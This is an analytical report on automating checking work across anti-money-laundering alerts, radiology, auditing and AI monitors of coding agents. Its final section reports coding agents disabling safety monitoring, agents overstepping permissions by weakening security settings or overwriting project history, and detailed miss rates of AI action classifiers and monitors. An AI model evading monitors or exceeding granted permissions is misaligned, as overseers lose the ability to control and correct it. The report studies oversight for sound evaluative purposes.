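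The two companies regularly sampled alerts from the groups below 20 to estimate how many would lead to a SAR if investigated. From at least April 2020, the samples showed that some groups below the threshold had a high expected yield of SARs, in some instances higher than groups above it, but the companies didn't change the threshold until December 2023. The uninvestigated alerts included suspicious activity worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Merrill paid a $7.5 million penalty in June 2026 without admitting the findings.

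Lowering the threshold would have created more cases, and Bank of America seems to have been short of people to handle them. In a December 2024 order, the OCC, which supervises national banks, criticised the bank's thresholds for turning alerts into cases and its failure to provide enough resources for investigations. In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against the bank. FinCEN's share was $1.2 billion, which includes a credit of $750 million for the OCC's own penalty, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*.

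That sum covered much wider failures than one threshold. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* presents the fine as a warning to compliance officers who lack investigators with real authority and proper oversight of their monitoring technology. At Merrill, though, the technology worked as the company had configured it. The company's own tests revealed the problem, but it ignored them for more than three years, so better software would not have helped.

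### Permission to close alerts in the United States

A case at a much smaller bank concerns the automatic closing of alerts more directly. In May 2026 the OCC (2026) announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York, whose payment business had grown quickly. The OCC's *Consent Order* found that the bank's automated triage system closed a very high percentage of all alerts, and that flaws in its logic, data and methods had made it close alerts that people should have seen. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

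The OCC objected to the flaws, not to automatic closing itself. It ordered the bank to employ enough trained staff and to hire an independent consultant to look for suspicious activity the bank had failed to report.

American regulators have otherwise become more welcoming to AI. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed that it would generally act against a bank with a properly designed programme only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. When deciding whether to act, its director would consider whether the bank used innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate the programme's effectiveness. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), the proposal accepts that banks cannot detect and report everything. The Federal Reserve proposed similar rules in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).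 If such rules take effect, one missed report should cost a bank less, so banks will have less financial reason to review alerts that are unlikely to uncover a crime.

Meanwhile, practical guidance has become thinner. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued ten days after FinCEN's proposal, announced new joint guidance from three regulators on how banks should test and supervise their models. It also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work. The new guidance is not binding. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast, and the regulators plan to ask for public comments on them separately. A bank that wants an AI agent to close alerts therefore has official encouragement and an example of what can happen if the agent closes the wrong ones, but no official error rate to aim for.

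### Staffing of anti-money-laundering teams

The available evidence on staffing does not suggest that automation has reduced total human work. *How AI is reshaping the future of transaction monitoring*, by the accounting and consulting firm EY, reports a 2025 survey in which 30% of Nordic banks had introduced some AI into transaction monitoring. Many institutions were still trying out the idea. EY expects fewer false alarms to free compliance staff for harder investigations, but finds that banks need larger and more specialised data and compliance teams to run the new tools. K2 Integrity, another consultancy, thinks the American reforms will require more staff and resources.

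Both firms sell advice to banks and would benefit from larger compliance budgets, and neither provides employee counts over time. But their view fits the enforcement cases, in which the OCC faulted both Bank of America and Community Federal for having too few people. A bank that cuts its investigators as soon as software lowers the number of alerts may have to hire them back to check the alerts it closed.

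| Stage | Card fraud | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Capability on a test | High, judging by its wide use; no comparable public test | Best language model passed 43% of cases in one vendor's test |
| Performance in the field | Good enough to screen most card payments; recent independent error rates unknown | More reports and fewer false alarms at HSBC, by its own count; share of laundering missed unknown |
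| Permission to close items without human review | Yes: software approves and declines payments alone | Partial: software filters out many alerts, and the bank answers for its mistakes |
| Fewer human hours | Probably fewer hours per payment, since customers check many alerts; total staffing unknown | No sign of a fall; total hours unknown |

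## Two dated forecasts about jobs: radiologists and auditors

People who promise that software will cut the work of bank investigators rarely say when. Forecasters did give dates for radiologists and auditors, whose work also consists of checking, and most of those dates have passed.

### What Hinton said in November 2016

"People should stop training radiologists now," Geoffrey Hinton said on stage at a machine learning conference in Toronto. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then hedged: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Kawthalkar's *Should I have become a radiologist?* dates the remark to 24 November 2016, which puts the five-year mark in late 2021 and the ten-year mark in late November 2026.

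Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that neither of the two AI researchers sharing the stage objected. Almost ten years later, he distinguishes Hinton's prediction about what AI would be able to do from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what AI would be able to do, but the advice also depended on what radiologists do all day, how many scans doctors would order, and who may legally sign a report.

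Even the prediction is ambiguous, because Hinton did not say which tasks deep learning would do better than radiologists. He could have meant spotting one disease on one kind of image, or reading everything that arrives in a hospital's radiology department.

### AI and radiologists on reading tasks

In the narrow sense, Hinton was right almost immediately. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released products that beat radiologists on benchmark tests for many other diseases.

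The broad meaning is harder to test. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) gave 50 difficult cases to radiologists, trainees and five leading general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qualified radiologists got 79% of the CT cases, 89% of the X-rays and 98% of the MRI scans right, beating every model on all three. Trainees scored between 53% and 58%. Because the researchers chose hard cases, the results are weak evidence about routine scans, and AI companies have since replaced all five models. But in September 2025, with 14 months left of Hinton's ten years, general-purpose models still did worse than radiologists on hard cases.

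Models built for radiology have become broader, but their developers do not describe them as replacements for radiologists. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a model that drafts reports from images and a patient's history, notes that most such models still handle only one kind of image, usually the chest X-ray. Developers also rarely test them on the exams that radiologists must pass. *Astra* (2026) presents a model that drafts reports on CT scans of several body parts. In a trial with doctors of varying experience, it sped up the drafting of chest CT reports by 29.6% and made abdominal reports 11.3% more complete. These gains are useful, but they come from doctors working with AI, so they do not test Hinton's claim that AI would do better than doctors.

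AI tools also tend to perform worse in hospitals than in tests. Mousa reports that a tool's performance can drop by up to 20 percentage points on data from hospitals other than the one that supplied its training images. Among 2024 models whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one. A radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because metal leaves bright streaks on the image.

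In March 2026, Mitchell Katz said that AI could immediately replace "a great deal of radiologists." He runs NYC Health + Hospitals, which Radiology Business (2026) calls America's largest public hospital system. The argument for replacing radiologists rests on cost savings and on results in screening mammography, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an article by a vendor that disagrees. Mammography is the best case for the argument, as the MASAI trial showed, but it is only one of radiologists' many tasks.

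A commenter on the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed a fair test for the ten-year version of the forecast, which is whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026 if no law required a trained physician. The published comparisons do not show that it can. The strongest models of late 2026 may be much closer than those of 2025, but that possibility is not enough to support a result the forecaster called obvious.

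Even if AI had clearly outperformed radiologists, that would not have shown that hospitals would do better without them. In Knowable Magazine, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines a tool that finds 95% of the nodules on lung scans when radiologists find 90%. If the two made their mistakes independently, together they would find 99.5%, and a hospital that dismissed its radiologists would miss ten times as many nodules as one that used both. In practice the gap would be smaller, because faint nodules are hard for both to find and radiologists may stop looking carefully once they trust the tool.

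### Radiologist numbers, vacancies and pay

The economist Christoph Herpfer estimates that the number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The same article reports signs of a shortage. In May 2026, 1,470 of the 7,469 active job postings for radiologists had been open for more than 60 days.

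Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa gives $520,000, apparently for the same year, but that figure probably comes from the previous survey, since a 9% rise to $571,000 implies about $524,000 the year before. Mousa's figure was already 48% higher than average pay in 2015.

*Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, grew by 55% after Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. That implies about 260 in 2016. Mayo is famous and can attract patients and doctors from elsewhere, so the national growth of 10% is a better guide to what happened to the job.

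Hospitals did not follow Hinton's advice. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. If they had stopped taking radiology trainees for five years from 2017, when they might have been taking about 1,000 a year, the country would now have some 5,000 fewer radiologists. It already has more than 7,000 advertised radiology jobs. The forecast still seems to have done some harm. A radiology trainee writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

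The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology employment will rise 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a reposted news article. These projections mostly extend past staffing patterns, so they would be a poor guide if AI began to read most scans alone.

### Why radiologists kept their jobs

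Most tools detect only one kind of problem. A model may check a chest CT for lung nodules, but a radiologist still has to examine the ribs, the heart and the top of the liver on the same scan. Such a tool can make the reading safer without making it much shorter. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models, according to Mousa, but only a minority of the scans that Americans have.

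Counts of approved products overstate how much of radiologists' work AI covers. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that 25 AI radiology devices were on the American market in 2016, and that regulators approved 253 more in the last year. By early 2026 the total exceeded 1,000, but only about half of American radiologists used AI at all.

Mayo's radiology department has a 40-person AI team, and the clinic as a whole uses more than 250 models. One of these narrow tools measures the volume of a patient's kidneys, which the radiologist Theodora Potretzke used to do largely by hand with an on-screen ruler. She told Lohr that it saves her 15 to 30 minutes each time, but she does not hand over "interpretive conclusions" to the technology.

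Reading is also only part of the job. A 2012 study found that staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went on supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and similar work. If those proportions still held, a machine that did *all* the reading would free about a third of the profession's hours, which would be a large cut but far from the end of the occupation. But the study may understate how much radiologists read today. One of Mousa's readers objected that many now work from home and do little else. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded an AI company, used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies in a night shift. Automated reading most threatens radiologists with jobs like that.

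Growth in the number of scans can offset much of the time AI saves. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If AI had halved reading time over that period and other work per scan had stayed the same, each scan would have taken 82% as many hours as before (18% for reading and 64% for everything else). With 25% more scans, total hours would have been 102.5% of the old level, so hospitals would still have needed slightly more radiologists.

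Several writers go further and argue that faster reading *causes* more scans. Economists call demand elastic when people buy a lot more of something because its price, or the wait for it, has fallen. Radiology's switch from film to digital images is a good precedent. Within a year of switching, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital were 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT. Where departments went digital, typical waits for an X-ray report fell by half or more, and doctors ordered more imaging. Insured Americans had 60% more scans per person in 2008 than in 2000. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs in the switch to digital.

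That account fits the 2000s better than the decade since Hinton's forecast. If AI had made reading quick and cheap, waits should have fallen again, but Radiology Business reports that the time from scan to report more than doubled over a decade. Researchers took this as a sign that the workforce had reached its limit. The additional scans probably have more to do with an ageing population, wider insurance coverage and faster scanners than with AI reading. AI may still have contributed, since scanner manufacturers use it to speed up and clean up images. If so, it has so far created more reading work than it has removed.

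Laws and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. To sell a tool that works without a doctor, a company must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that the software will reject scans it can't read reliably, such as blurred images or those from an unusual scanner. Malpractice insurers are wary because a faulty algorithm could harm thousands of patients in the same way before anyone noticed. Some policies cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, and one insurer offers a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion".

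For most of the decade, these rules probably mattered less than the narrowness of the tools. Letting a product work alone does little good if it checks for only one disease in a scan that might show fifty. The rules will matter more as models that can draft a whole report improve, and Katz's complaint suggests that some hospital managers already see them as the main obstacle. Europe's certificate for software that clears normal mammograms, which Vara announced in September 2026, shows that regulators may relax such rules one task at a time.

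The growth in radiologist jobs is therefore weaker evidence about AI and employment than it first appears, because it happened while AI was reading only a small share of scans. It does not show how many radiologists hospitals will need if AI reads nearly every scan.

### Hinton's revisions

Hinton has changed the forecast at least three times. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he predicted that AI would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, between 2033 and 2038. In a 2025 email to Lohr, he wrote that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and a radiologist together to do most of the interpretation within a few years.

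Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), an interview from June, gives the fullest account of the failure. Hinton gave two main reasons. He had overlooked how many more scans people would want if reading them became cheaper, and he had misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and took a job only interpreting scans. Hinton agreed that he had been "way early", but he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones.

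The new version is harder to check than the old one. It has no date, and when the interviewer asked whether there would be fewer radiologists or more, Hinton said he didn't know for sure. He also remembered the original as a forecast that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years. That goes beyond his 2016 prediction, which was only about capability.

Gans thinks the prediction failed because AI had enough labelled images for only a minority of diagnoses and somebody still had to know which model to use on which scan, and that the prescription failed because Hinton had not studied the job. Gans admits that he found the argument compelling in 2016. For their book *Prediction Machines*, he and his co-authors looked at what radiologists do and found five roles that would remain for people in the short and medium term, including choosing the image, interpreting the machine's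 output and overruling it.

Gans also compares radiologists, an obvious early target for AI, to the canary in a coal mine, and takes comfort from the fact that the canary is alive. This wider lesson is harder to agree with, because the comparison works only if radiologists have faced the danger that Hinton described. They have not faced it yet, since AI has not taken over most of the reading.

### The World Economic Forum's survey of 2015

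Auditing is also monitoring work. An auditor checks thousands of a company's invoices and ledger entries for the few that are wrong or invented, then signs an opinion that investors rely on. The best-known dated forecast about auditing appears in the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015). In March 2015, one of the Forum's expert councils asked executives and specialists in information technology when each of 21 "tipping points" would occur, including "30% of corporate audits performed by AI".

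The council received 816 responses. For each tipping point, respondents could choose a time from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or answer "never". The average expected year for the audit item was 2025, excluding respondents who answered "never". 75.4% of respondents chose ten years or less.

The 75.4% is the share of respondents who thought AI would probably reach the mark by 2025, not the probability that it would. Some of them may have thought it only slightly more likely than not. The respondents came from the industry that would supply the technology, not from audit firms. *Innovation in audit takes the analytics, AI route*, an essay published by the accounting firm Deloitte, nevertheless cited the survey as evidence that big changes might be coming to the profession.

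Nobody can score the forecast properly, because the council did not define "performed by AI". It could mean that AI carries out 30% of audits entirely, does 30% of the work on a typical audit, or is used somewhere in 30% of audits. The forecast has failed under the first meaning, since the law generally requires a licensed auditor or firm to take responsibility for the opinion, but it could easily have come true under the last. There is no known official count for any of the three.

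At least as many of the survey's respondents expected that by 2025 driverless cars would make up a tenth of the cars on American roads (78%), 3D printers would make 5% of consumer products (81%), and a surgeon would have transplanted a 3D-printed liver (76%). None of these happened. That does not prove the respondents wrong about audits, but it suggests that people in the technology industry were too optimistic about dates in general.

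### Frey and Osborne's 94%

The Forum's page on audits also cites an Oxford study, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which gives accountants and auditors a 94% probability of "computerisation". Frey and Osborne meant something narrower than that the profession will almost certainly disappear, and interpreting the number requires knowing how they calculated it.

They started with 702 occupations. With a group of machine learning researchers, they picked the 70 about which they felt most confident and labelled each one 1 if computers could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. Accountants and auditors got a 1. Frey and Osborne then described every occupation by nine measures of things that computers found difficult, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. Finally, they trained a statistical model to work out from these nine measures how likely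 an occupation was to deserve a 1. The model gives each occupation a score, f, and converts it into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of about 2.75 gives 94%.

The 94% therefore rests partly on the researchers' own judgement that auditing was automatable. The model's estimates sometimes contradicted their labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* points out that restaurant servers, labelled 0, also came out at 94%, and judicial law clerks, labelled 1, at only 41%. But Frey and Osborne had no record of occupations that computers had taken over, so they could check the model only against more of their own labels. When they trained it on half of the 70 occupations, it reproduced their labels for the other half well, which shows that their opinions were consistent but not that they were correct.

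Some neighbouring results look odd for the same reason. Compliance officers, who also check records for signs of wrongdoing, got 8%, and financial examiners got 17%. The researchers had labelled compliance officers 0. It is hard to believe that auditing was several times easier to automate than either job.

The study has no firm date either. Frey and Osborne wrote that jobs at high risk could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", which means between 2023 and 2033. They also wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". In later lecture slides, Osborne described the aim as predicting "automatability by 2030". Other people repeated the numbers without these cautions. The study's headline result was that 47% of American employment was at high risk, but the Forum's page said that up to 47% of jobs were "highly likely to become computerized"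 in 10 to 20 years.

### What is known about audits since

There is much less evidence about what followed the forecast for auditors than for radiologists. The United States still employs more than a million accountants and auditors, so the occupation has not vanished. But that total combines people who audit with people who keep accounts and prepare tax returns, so it would not show a fall in one group if a rise in another offset it. The number of hours AI has saved on audits is unknown, as is its effect on the errors and frauds that auditors miss. Missed fraud is hard to count because it often comes to light only when a company runs out of money or an employee reports it.

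Herpfer, the economist who estimated the growth in radiologists, compares them to accountants. He says people in the 1990s expected spreadsheets to eliminate accountants, but the software took over routine calculation and accountants moved into more complex advisory work. This is plausible, and it shows that the profession has survived one wave of automation. But a spreadsheet cannot read a contract or question an invoice, so the precedent is a weak guide to what AI will do.

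### Two different errors

Hinton and the Forum's respondents knew much more about the technology than about the jobs. Hinton pictured a radiologist who only read scans, and the respondents were judging a job in another industry. The evidence the Forum's page gives for automated audits is an article about IBM's Watson system diagnosing lung cancer.

Hinton's forecast is easier to test than the audit forecast. He named a standard, doing better than radiologists, that researchers could at least try to measure, and he added advice that people could follow or ignore. His forecast was specific enough to be proved wrong, and it was mostly wrong. The audit forecast looks more precise because it has a date and a percentage, but the percentage means very little without a definition of "performed".

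Experts also disagreed about which profession was in danger. Frey and Osborne did not rate radiologists separately, but they gave physicians and surgeons as a group a 0.4% chance of automation. Three years later, Hinton thought it obvious that machines would overtake radiologists within five years. Frey and Osborne's method gave a lot of weight to the social and manual parts of a job, which Hinton's forecast left out. Their estimate better predicted radiologists' employment over the next decade, but because it was an average for the whole group, it could not show how much AI would be built for radiology.

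### How to score a late forecast

Both forecasts could still come true late. AI may come to read most scans, and models that can draft a full report make that more likely than it was in 2016. Frey and Osborne's claim about auditors has until 2030 or 2033 to come true. The survey's 30% could also be reached, but nobody can check that until the figure is defined.

A forecast with a date should count as a miss when the date passes, even if the event happens later. Otherwise no forecast could be shown to be wrong, because the event might still happen. But the length of the delay is also worth recording, because it helps to correct the next forecast. If AI does better than radiologists across the board in 2033, that will be 17 years after Hinton's forecast, more than three times the five years he predicted and 1.7 times his ten-year fallback.

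Whether it matters that a forecast comes true late depends on the decision based on its date. A doctor who began four years of radiology training in 2017, then specialised for a year, could have been working since 2022. Even if AI took over all the scan reading in 2036, that doctor would have had 14 years of well-paid work first and would still have other work to do. The 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would therefore still be bad even if the prediction behind it eventually came true. A hospital deciding whether to sign a 20-year lease on reading rooms could judge the same forecast differently.

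| Stage | Radiologists | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Capability on a test | Better than people on many single findings; not shown across all scans by Hinton's ten-year limit | Unknown: Frey and Osborne's 94% is a judgement, not a test result |
| Performance in the field | Helpful on narrow tasks, often weaker than in tests | Unknown |
| Permission to close items without human review | Rare: American public insurance requires a physician's final reading | No for the audit opinion, which a licensed auditor or firm must sign |
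| Fewer human hours | No: about 10% more American radiologists in ten years, with many vacancies | Unknown |

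## AI systems that monitor other AI systems: forecasts and record so far

An AI agent that writes software may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon. Nearly all are harmless, but one might delete a database that other people are using. Checking for such commands is monitoring work, like checking mammograms or card payments. Most forecasts that AI monitors will take over this work are for dates between 2027 and 2030, so nobody can score them yet. But the companies that build the agents already use AI monitors on a large scale, and they published some results in 2026.

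### Gartner's forecasts for guardian agents

Gartner (2025) calls AI products that monitor other AI systems "guardian agents". In June 2025 it predicted that by 2030 they would make up "at least 10 to 15%" of markets for agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions on its own. It described three uses: reviewing what AI systems produce, tracking what agents do so that a person or another AI can follow up, and blocking or changing agents' actions. Gartner argued that people can't keep up with groups of agents that communicate at high speed. In a poll of 147 technology managers that May, only 28% had deployed any agents.

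Gartner's first market guide to guardian agents, which The Hacker News (2026) dates to 25 February 2026, seems to contain a lower forecast. An online summary, *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, gives guardian agents at least 6% of the agentic AI market by 2030, or more than $3 billion a year. Other accounts of the guide differ. AgilePoint, a vendor that offers copies of it, repeats the $3 billion without a percentage, while the blog post *The One Percent* still gives 10 to 15%. The lower figure fits the dollar amount better, because the summary cites an estimate of $52.6 billion for the whole market in 2030. Of that, 6% is $3.2 billion, and 10 to 15% is $5.3 billion to $7.9 billion.

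Even if the 6% figure is correct, Gartner may not have become less optimistic. Both forecasts are shares of the agentic AI market in 2030, but Gartner appears to have narrowed its definition of a guardian agent. In 2025 the definition included software that only observed other agents. According to the summary, a product must now also keep a catalogue of the agents, assess them continuously and be able to enforce rules while they run. The stricter definition would lower the share even if companies bought exactly what Gartner originally expected.

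Both forecasts are about market share, which measures what companies buy and not any of the four stages of automation. Computer-aided detection was used on three-quarters of Medicare patients' mammograms but did not make radiologists more accurate. The guide's other predictions have the same limitation. It predicts that guardian agents will account for 5 to 7% of spending on agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in early 2026. It also predicts that by 2029, at least 70% of organisations will have replaced about half of the older security systems that protect their AI agents with independent guardian agents. Replacing one kind of software with another may not change how many people do the monitoring.

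### OpenAI's targets for automated research

More ambitious forecasts concern AI systems that would correct faults in other AI systems as well as find them. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. The team's first goal was to build an AI system about as good as a human researcher at alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when its two leaders had left. The original deadline of July 2027 has not yet passed.

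OpenAI set two new targets in October 2025, this time for AI research in general. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that the company wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and, by 2028, a system that could handle entire research projects. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* gives the second deadline as March 2028 and quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying, "We may totally fail at this goal."

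In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is a claim about capability, and OpenAI chose the definition and made the measurements itself. People at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. The March 2028 target remains in place.

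OpenAI expects that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research, so the newer targets partly continue the Superalignment team's aim. But the intern-level result is weak evidence of progress toward that aim, because the definition of "intern-level" covers well-defined tasks of any kind and does not require the system to choose which problems to study.

### Monitors that read coding agents' work

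AI systems already check a great deal of the code written at AI companies. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that reads every pull request, or proposed change to shared code, at OpenAI. More than 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer were positive, which suggests that its comments were useful but doesn't show how many faults it missed.

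OpenAI also runs a monitor that looks for misconduct by coding agents. It reads the record of a whole session, including the agent's inputs, written reasoning and commands. Earlier in 2026 the company said this monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from unusual local set-ups. The system sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

IT Brief UK reported that in the monitor's first five months, about 1,000 out of tens of millions of sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many of those came from employees testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level of alert, which is reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model deliberately works towards a hidden goal.

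If there were 20 million sessions, about one in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. That is roughly seven a day, which a small team could easily read. The monitor therefore raises very few false alarms at this level, but the share of misconduct it misses is unknown. OpenAI's evidence on this is that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, and others too. But employees can only report what they notice, so those cases were probably easier to detect than average. The lack of alerts at the highest level could mean that nothing so serious happened, or that the monitor missed it.

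By the end of October OpenAI had added more layers to its monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally human responders. The company also audits current internal traffic, which could reveal misconduct that nobody had reported. A week earlier, Zorz's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) had described incidents in which OpenAI's agents disabled safety monitoring during routine coding tasks.

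### Classifiers in place of user approval

Coding agents used to ask the user for approval before taking a risky step. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave most of these decisions to software.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs permission for anything outside, such as connecting to a website. In a mode called Auto-review, a separate AI agent grants or refuses permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. Without Auto-review, it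 would have asked the user about all 720.

Dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's own traffic to test the reviewer properly, so the researchers created artificial ones. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions where an overeager agent went beyond what the user wanted, for example by weakening a security setting to finish a task. It checks only requests to leave the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not protect against a model that is hiding its intentions.

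Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar feature called auto mode. Some actions, such as reading files or editing code within the project, need no check. A fast filter checks the rest and is designed to flag too many actions rather than too few. If it flags an action, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides whether to block it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its employees and 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its authority.

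| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning step removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the dangerous actions the filter had caught. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" code as permission to overwrite the project's history.

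Miss rates also depend heavily on the choice of test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's permission (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Auto mode allows some of the missed actions without a check, but it still missed 70% of those that should have reached the classifier. The testers wrote the scenarios to be difficult, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it still gives good reason not to treat the 17% miss rate as a fixed property of the product.

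### A test of people against the classifier

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and began extending it to most of its other apps in October. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change. In the main experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's requests. Once per session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

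The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change.

Combining auto mode with the testers' review would have helped very little. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so together they would have caught 89.6% of the total. A radiologist can add a lot to software by noticing what it misses, which a user who has almost stopped reading the requests will rarely do.

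The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so real developers might be more careful. Anthropic also cites users' 97% approval rate for permission requests, which is weak evidence of carelessness because nearly all requests are harmless. OpenAI's AI reviewer approves even more, 99%. The decline during a session is stronger evidence, because the planted command was equally dangerous whenever it appeared.

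Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

The realistic alternative to an AI monitor was often no review at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and many users had written rules that allowed almost any command. This helps explain why AI monitors were allowed to act alone much sooner than software that reads mammograms. The classifier only had to do better than users who were barely checking, and the companies could change a default setting in their own product without approval from a medical regulator or an insurer.

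People still make some of the decisions. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users also pay more attention to larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions.

The change clearly reduces interruptions. Codex stops for approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The hours saved are harder to estimate, because approving a request may take only seconds, and a user who no longer has to do it can run several agents at once, which produces more code to review. Business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull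 requests, although the most productive teams may have adopted it first.

### Ten million actions a day

Axelsson's arithmetic for intrusion detectors also applies to AI monitors. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. By Bayes' rule,

share of alerts that are real = (0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.9%

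Every day, the monitor would raise 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, and would miss ten harmful actions. If each alert took five minutes to check, the company would need about 105 people working eight-hour days, although checking the correct alerts would take less than one person's day.

These inputs are invented, and the true share of harmful actions is unknown. Even if harmful actions were ten times as common, only about 8% of the alerts would be real.

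Adding another AI monitor to check the alerts could make the work manageable. The table shows the effect of a monitor that keeps 95% of the real alerts but only 1% of the false ones. It also shows what would happen at the rates Anthropic measured for auto mode if people had to read every alert.

| Monitor | False alarms per day | Harmful actions missed per day | Share of alerts that are real | Hours to check all alerts |
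|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 10,000 | 10 | 0.9% | 841 |
| The same, with another monitor checking its alerts | 100 | 14 or 15 | 46% | 15 |
| Anthropic's rates: 83% detection, 0.4% false alarms | 40,000 | 17 | 0.2% | 3,340 |

With the extra monitor, two people could do work that would otherwise need 105, but four or five more actions would be missed each day. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the extra monitor will clear 99% of the false alarms, when two models may wrongly flag the same action for the same reason. Auto mode's reasoning step removed only about 95% of false alarms, and it also discarded more of the real alerts than this example allows.

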